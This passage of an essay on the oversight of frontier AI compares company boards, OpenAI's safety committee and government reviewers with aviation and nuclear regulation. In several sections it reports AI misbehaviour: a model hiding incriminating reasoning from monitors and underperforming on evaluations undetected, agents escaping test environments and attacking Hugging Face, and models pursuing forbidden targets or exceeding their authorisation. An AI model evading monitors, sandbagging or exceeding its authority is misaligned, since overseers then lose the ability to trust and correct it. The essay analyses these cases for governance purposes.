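If each director spends 20 hours on her own part, the board does 100 hours of checking with little duplication, twice what it managed when everyone read the same papers for a day. The outside reviewers spent more than six times as long on DeepMind's case, so the directors will still have to take much of the argument on trust. They should at least record in their signed notes which parts they did not check.

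## What the boards of AI companies can check

To run a meeting like that, directors need technical skill, time, access to documents, independence from the executives and the power to refuse. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had more power than most boards but little information they could rely on.

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back, with a mostly new board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey describes one such occasion in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that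 a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

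Toner needed no technical knowledge to ask for the paperwork, and other lay directors could do the same. But once the directors decided they could not rely on what they were told, they used their greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, who was then reinstated. A board also needs smaller powers, such as the power to delay a release until it has seen the test results.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to both the executives and the board, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*. The executives would make the decisions, but the board could reverse them.

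### From a panel of insiders to an independent committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine original members were Altman and five of the company's technical leaders, including its chief scientist and its heads of preparedness and security. These six understood the models very well, but they would be reviewing their own work. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that observers worried a panel of insiders might provide little or no independent oversight.

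In September, OpenAI removed Altman and the staff from the committee. As OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) sets out, four outside directors remained:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US military's Cyber Command;
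- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee became more independent but lost most of its knowledge of how OpenAI builds its models. Kolter was the only AI researcher left. Executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the safety and security teams would report to it regularly. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for the o1 model.

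The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed on conditions. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the company had to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, but not on the company's board. He could observe all the company board's meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions.

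Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. O'Brien writes that the committee can halt a release, whereas Kolter spoke of being able to "request delays". The difference would matter in a dispute, because an executive can decline a request. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

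Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. All four members have had demanding careers elsewhere, and Kolter was running a university department. Without its own staff, the committee would have to get almost everything it knows about a model from the people who want to release it.

The committee also has a conflict of interest. It belongs to the Foundation, which controls the company and owns a large stake in it, so a release that makes the company more valuable also makes the Foundation richer. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The rule that safety comes before money is meant to deal with this conflict, but no outsider can watch the committee apply it.

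### A second AI researcher joins

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He calls these subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

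Christiano's figure for the next year is 400,000 times higher than the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave as an example of a safety objective. The two aren't strictly comparable, since his covers AI development as a whole and theirs covers a single system. But a director who believes Christiano's figure will want much stronger evidence before approving a release than one who thinks such a catastrophe is science fiction.

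Christiano writes that his joining the committee is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The warning is sensible because people might otherwise take his membership as evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

### How a decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the route for a model that might cause severe harm.

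1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, called High or Critical, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work and what risk remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
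6. The board's committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group does most of the technical checking, but the executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The executives might not reappoint members who object too often, and the committee would then be relying on a group that had lost the people most willing to object. The executives can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

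A release does not need the committee's consent and goes ahead unless the board intervenes, so inaction by the committee has the same effect as approval. Suppose the committee closely examines one release in five and would catch half of the unsafe ones it examines. It would then stop 10% of unsafe releases. If every release needed its consent after an equally close examination, it would stop 50%.

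The written rules also now give the board less direct access to the Safety Advisory Group's reports. In 2023, the group was to send them to both the executives and the board. Under the 2025 version, its recommendations go to the executives, and the committee is "given visibility into processes" and may require reports from the executives. The committee may in practice receive everything the group writes, but if it doesn't, a director would have to suspect that a report exists before she could demand it.

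OpenAI handles changes to its safety rules in a similar way. In 2024, it wrote that the committee would approve its integrated safety framework. Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and the executives decide. For its separate Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for purposes of European law. Neither procedure clearly gives the committee a vote on the thresholds it later has to enforce.

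Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so some of these steps may have changed. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before its public release. This is an improvement because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and a committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed them until after the break-in.

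The staff who supply the evidence may have changed too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the committee did about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra strained this process more than any earlier model because it was the first that OpenAI rated Critical. The rating, which was for cybersecurity, means the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

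| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |
| 9 September | Christiano published his statement on joining the board |

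The first entry comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the next two from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* says "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient. Neither it nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group. These are OpenAI's two main public explanations of the most dangerous model it had released. The committee may have worked on Astra throughout August, but readers cannot learn from either document whether it reviewed the decision, asked for changes or merely heard about it.

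The order of events also makes the decision hard to assess. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. It paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In its 1 September announcement, it both described the safeguards a Critical model needs and concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI may have settled the standard internally much earlier. If it did not, what Astra could pass could have influenced the standard. A committee could find out when the standard was settled by asking for the dated drafts.

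Directors could also have asked good technical questions using only OpenAI's published figures. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including classifiers that detect misuse and a team that investigates it, so a director would want to know how often an attacker gets past the refusals and the other safeguards combined.

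OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning as it works and can stop it if it seems about to do something unauthorised. But the company found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

One of OpenAI's most reassuring results comes from a simulated hacking test with bait, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. If Astra can hide what it is doing in some tests, directors should ask how the testers know that it did not recognise this one and behave accordingly. OpenAI points out that the evidence of hiding came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer security rules than its predecessor overall. That may be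 a sufficient answer, but the bait test and the monitoring results appeared in separate announcements two days apart, so readers had to compare the two to see the doubt.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model improved on earlier ones by being less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and meeting that bar.

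It is not public whether the executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee stopped the release. Jain's statement does not identify who made the decision. Neither does OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk, which gives the model as an example of holding back when the company needs more time.

The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's process can reject a model, but much weaker evidence about the committee. The executives may have dropped the model on their own initiative, because they expected the committee to object, or because it did object. In the first case, the company would have done the same without a committee. OpenAI could say in one sentence which of these happened, without revealing anything about the model.

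### The dismissed researchers' letter

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Directors who wanted staff to explain the weak points of a safety case might well have asked these researchers first.

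In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and write that they believe their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and writes that he discussed this with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that she asked the company to remove this access when she no longer needed it, that it did not, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. This is their side of a dispute about their dismissal, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

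Their warning does not depend entirely on who was right. They write that the dismissals, and the rumours that followed, have made former colleagues afraid to speak, because nobody knows which conduct is still acceptable. They ask OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to embed outside assessors;
- avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, for as long as it relies on monitoring for safety;
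- reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, and write down how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's public statement of 9 October supported the first request, and the company signed its agreements with outside assessors the following month.

The third request matters most for the committee. Its members hear from the safety teams regularly, but the launch officials heard only the view of Thiokol's managers, not that of its engineers. If staff believe an awkward conversation could get them fired, they will voice fewer doubts in their briefings to the committee. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the committee would have reason to ask the remaining researchers privately whether they now hold anything back.

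### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. A year earlier, Bonta had negotiated the conditions that gave Kolter's committee its role. No court has yet tested his allegations.

Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so "without proper oversight". He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also calls the attack one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

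Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replies that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

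The oversight in these allegations is mainly the monitoring of test runs, which is the job of engineers. But if Bonta is right that there were 80 incidents and that OpenAI missed or ignored the signs, it matters how many incidents the committee heard about, and when. Delaware's courts asked the same kind of question about what Blue Bell's directors had been told about listeria. The committee's confidential minutes may become evidence, and the public could then learn more about how the committee works from this lawsuit than from two years of company announcements.

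Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court might count far more violations, but the orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

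### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic has tried to make its board more independent by letting a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, choose some of the directors. The Trust can appoint a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it wanted directors who answer to someone other than investors. A large enough majority of shareholders can still change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

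Under the scaling policy Anthropic used in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, not the Long-Term Benefit Trust, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They then shared the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust. The board's clearest power was over the policy, since it had to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Under these rules, the directors should have seen that change and could have asked why it was so urgent.

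In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety. It also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. But the change makes the directors' job harder, because they can no longer just compare a fixed promise with what the company did. They also have to judge how far ahead Anthropic is and how much risk competition from its rivals justifies.

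| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's board and Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who has technical skill? | Two AI researchers from outside management, since September 2026 | The chief executive is an AI researcher. The directors whom the Trust had appointed by mid-2025 came from the software and entertainment industries. |
| Do they have time and staff? | The members have other careers, and it is unclear whether they have technical staff of their own. | Also unclear |
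| What can they see? | Briefings, any reports they demand, and at least one outside assessor's full findings | Under the 2025 policy, the reports behind each decision |
| Are they independent of management? | No executives since 2024, but the Foundation owns a large stake | The chief executive sits on the board, and the trustees own no shares |
| Can they stop a model? | They can delay a release, and the full board can reverse a decision | The board can overrule executives, and the Trust can only appoint and remove directors |
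| Have they done so? | The chair declines to say | Not publicly known |

OpenAI's arrangement looks better for checking a particular safety case because it has outside directors who could understand one, though Anthropic's may better protect directors from investors. Anthropic has also shown METR more of its reasoning than most companies show anyone, and outsiders probably learned more about its models from that than they can from its board's structure.

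### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers mostly leave the decision to managers. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to councils of its own employees. The directors of its parent, Alphabet, have included John Hennessy, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but a director's expertise is of little use if the company's procedure does not bring him the safety case.

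Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to executive officers or their delegates, while internal audit and the board oversee the process in general. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, senior managers decide after reviewing the risk that remains. Meta's directors would also struggle to enforce a refusal, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can use his majority of the shareholder votes to replace them.

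xAI's 2025 framework provides for staff who take responsibility for particular risks. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, so an independent director would now have to understand both rockets and AI models, and to stand up to a controlling shareholder who runs the business.

Under their written rules, none of the four companies' boards has to consent before a model is released. Directors may ask searching questions in private, but outsiders have no record showing whether any of these boards has ever objected.

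### The White House accord

An agreement signed on 29 September 2026 might change this. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among them. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

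Each layer could make up for a weakness in another. Internal controls work every day, but the people proposing the plan run them. An outside auditor may see only what the company allows. An independent board committee can demand information the auditor could not get and act on what it learns. A government official can, at least in principle, compare companies.

But the layers of review could fail together, as they did with the Nimrod, if the auditor relied on the company's own records, the committee relied on the auditor, and the official relied on the committee.

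OpenAI has begun work on the second layer through its agreements with outside assessors. It already had a board committee, which it made independent two years before it signed. It is not clear that any of the other five signatories has formed a new committee. A company could also satisfy the wording with little effort by adding AI safety to the duties of its audit committee, whose members usually know more about accounts than about models and already have a lot to review.

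### Whether experts make better directors

Appointing more people like Kolter and Christiano could improve these committees, but nearly everyone who understands frontier models well has worked for an AI company, hopes to, or has friends who do. Kolter attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method the company uses to train its models. METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, began as a project of the research centre Christiano founded.

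None of this shows that either man would go easy on OpenAI. Christiano's published estimate of the risk suggests he would not, and he warns that the usual way of training AI agents could lead them to undermine human control. But directors can be reluctant to embarrass people they respect and have known for a long time, and experts trained in the same field may overlook the same problem even without a conflict of interest.

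Suppose a lay director has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw and always reports what he notices. An expert has a 60% chance of noticing it but, out of loyalty, reports it only half the time. The expert is still three times as likely to report the flaw, and he remains the better choice as long as he reports more than one in six of the flaws he notices.

The expert's effect on the other directors could matter more. If four lay directors look for the flaw independently, each with a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If the expert joins and the others leave the checking to him, the board's chance falls to his own 30%. If they keep looking, it rises to 54%. A board should therefore appoint the expert and still give the other members parts of the case to check.

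Conflicts of interest also do harm outside the company. Christiano kept his post as a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. That is the proper way to handle the conflict, but it means the government can no longer use him to test frontier models, the expertise he brings to OpenAI's committee. If each of the accord's six signatories looked for two such directors, they would need twelve, and would probably take many of them from universities, government and the organisations that assess AI companies.

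Companies could reduce the need for famous experts by giving committees a budget to hire less well-known ones as staff, as Calvin hoped. A staff engineer who works only for the committee can spend weeks on a safety case, while a professor who runs a department may have only a few evenings. A year after each decision, the committee could also publish whether it had asked for a delay or further tests. Outsiders could then judge its track record, and executives would find it harder to ignore its requests.

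Even a skilled and well-staffed committee would be deciding how much risk other people should bear. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for withholding the model, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Experts on a company's board can make its estimate of the risk more accurate, but the people exposed to that risk did not choose the experts and cannot remove them.

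## What government review bodies can check, and how they compare with company boards

Voters can remove a government, so a public body has a better claim than a company's directors to decide how much risk the public should bear. Such a body may still be unable to check a safety case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has decades of experience and can ground aircraft, but in March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX without properly understanding software that later contributed to two crashes.

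### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they made its nose tend to rise. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. On both accident flights the sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

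Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA could never employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it has to choose which checks to do itself, and it can only choose well if it knows which parts could cause deaths.

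The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the tail further to have the same effect. The largest single movement it could command rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators described a "relatively benign" system that became "much more aggressive", and asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, reported from the same review that the documents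 Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function.

A regulator that delegates most of its checks therefore depends on the manufacturer both to do those checks and to provide the information about which checks matter. Suppose the regulator keeps a fifth of the checks and would catch 80% of the serious flaws in those, while the manufacturer's staff would catch 50% of the flaws in the rest. If the regulator knows enough to keep the checks that cover 70% of the flaws, the two together catch 71% of all flaws. If it chooses at random, they catch 56%. If the manufacturer's papers make every flawed part look routine, the regulator's engineers never examine one, and the figure falls to 50%, the same as if the manufacturer had done all the checks.

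The reviewers found signs of "undue pressures" on the people at Boeing who held the FAA's authority, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make them independent enough. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had also assigned too few of its own specialists to the new design.

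This could happen without anyone breaking the certification rules. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and under the FAA's Changed Product Rule a manufacturer has to reassess only what a change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but it did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes or how they interact with the crew. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. AI developers release new model versions every few months, and a reviewer who looks only at the difference from the last version could also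 miss the combined effect of many changes.

The FAA also had a chance to stop the MAX after the first crash, in October 2018, and could legally have grounded it at any time. Nine days after the crash, it told airlines to give pilots a procedure to follow if the stabilizer on the tail moved on its own, and it let the aircraft keep flying. That winter, its own analysts estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA still let the MAX fly, expecting Boeing's fix to arrive in time. The second crash came within five months of the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

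Reconstructing all this took an international team of 29 people, including its chair, four weeks of meetings. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,640 person-hours, more than seven times what the outside reviewers spent on DeepMind's safety case. The team examined one part of one aircraft and had access to the manufacturer's documents.

The team itself defended delegation on the grounds that, under this same system, American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in the more than ten years before the crashes. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS and giving delegated staff more protection from their employers. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open, including the one to update the Changed Product Rule. But a regulator's certificate is weak evidence of safety if the manufacturer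 did most of the checking, so the Delaware court was right, for practical as well as legal reasons, to refuse to accept it as a substitute for oversight by Boeing's board.

### Public advice on nuclear reactors

In the United States, five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and vote on its most important decisions. Some have been engineers, and others came from law or politics. A part-time panel of up to 15 specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines applications to build and run reactors and sends the commissioners its written opinion. The panel has its own small staff.

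The committee holds most of its meetings in public and publishes its letters. Members who disagree can add comments to a letter. The commission's staff, who carry out their own much larger review, normally answer the committee's letters in writing. A commissioner who knows little about reactor physics can therefore compare what two groups of experts think of the same design, and so can a journalist or a rival engineer.

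In 1956 the committee advised the commission's predecessor that too little was known to be sure the Fermi reactor, planned for a site near Detroit, could run there without danger to the public. The agency approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's letter. When this became known, Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this harmed no one outside the plant.

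More recently, a warning from the committee led the company NuScale to change the design of a small reactor it wanted approved. The reactor was meant to cool itself in an emergency without pumps or operators. Its cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps control the nuclear reaction. In an accident the water would boil, leaving the boron behind, and the steam would condense into water with very little boron that would collect outside the core. In March 2020 the committee warned that if this water flowed back in, it could restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that the water would mix better. In July the committee supported approval but noted that operators could still cause the problem while trying to recover from an accident, which gave later reviewers a specific risk to examine.

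The defeater here concerned how several safe-looking features would interact, the kind of question the FAA's process missed with MCAS. The committee could look for this defeater because it had the whole design and the commission had been reviewing the application for three years.

The committee's advice is not binding, as the Fermi case showed, but a commissioner who ignores it must do so in public. It is also sensible that specialists judge whether the argument for safety is sound, while officials who answer to elected politicians decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The arrangement also depends on those politicians. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee back to its legal minimum and focus it on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

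### The American centre that tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a technical reviewer of frontier AI. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it tests models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

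CAISI does this on very little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funds at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan. Transformer describes the team as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but developers don't have to show the team anything, and officials can ignore what it tells them.

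In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to set up a review of the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how the review works.

1. Officials develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
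3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get the model early, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order does not create a licence or require anyone's permission to release a model. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports often give as the endpoint.

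Thirty days could be enough for a serious review of one safety case. Four people working full time for the 21 or so working days in that period would put in about 672 hours, slightly more than the outside team spent on DeepMind's safety case. The order provides for access to models, but it doesn't mention safety cases, the developer's monitors or its internal test reports. A government tester may find that a model can hack into a bank and still have no way to judge the developer's argument that its safeguards would prevent this.

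Even the tests cover only part of what matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way, and a tester would see the mistake only by going through every step. Testers still have no standard way of doing this.

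Outsiders know very little about how the government has applied the order. The White House finished the detailed framework around the start of August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose which companies took part. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process productive, but the reviewers' findings, if any, are not public. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so a review under the finished framework cannot have lasted much more than a month.

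The centre used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre had published nothing new by November, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help criminals. The nuclear committee leaves secrets out of the letters it publishes.

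### Power without the testers

The American government can restrict or delay an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order, citing national security, that made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No company board is known to have done anything comparable to one of its own models.

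But the centre had little influence on either decision. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the order, and that its director received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a struggle between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, his former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

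Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority predicts that power tends to shift to whoever has the information. In this case, the people with the best information had neither kind of authority, because they could not give orders and the officials who could did not depend on them. An order to stop made this way protects the public only if the officials happen to be right, and nobody can check their reasoning because they did not publish it.

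The centre has also become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that a closer connection will bring it attention and money, and both could happen. Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings have changed as long as the centre publishes none.

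In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force's leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. These leaders may employ people who can check a safety case, but they would themselves need the same sort of help as a lay board.

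### Britain's AI Security Institute

Transformer estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published technical descriptions of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The comparison may be a little unfair to the American centre, since the government had restricted what it could make public. The British findings are still good evidence that a government team can find problems in the most advanced models that the developer's own staff missed, and can find them in time for the developer to respond.

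The institute cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. Companies decide what it sees and for how long, which can leave gaps. For example, it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Like Transluce at OpenAI, it has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. A developer it badly embarrassed might provide its next model later or allow fewer days to test it. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but developers might then volunteer less than they do now to a body that cannot punish them.

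Its researchers have also helped to develop safety cases for AI, and have published outlines of how a developer could argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would contain a model that worked against its developer. Few teams in any government are as well prepared to review a full safety case. Before a release, though, the institute mostly tests the model's abilities and tries to get round its safeguards. These tests can supply strong evidence for or against one step of the argument, but the developer still decides how much that step matters.

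### The European Union's AI Office

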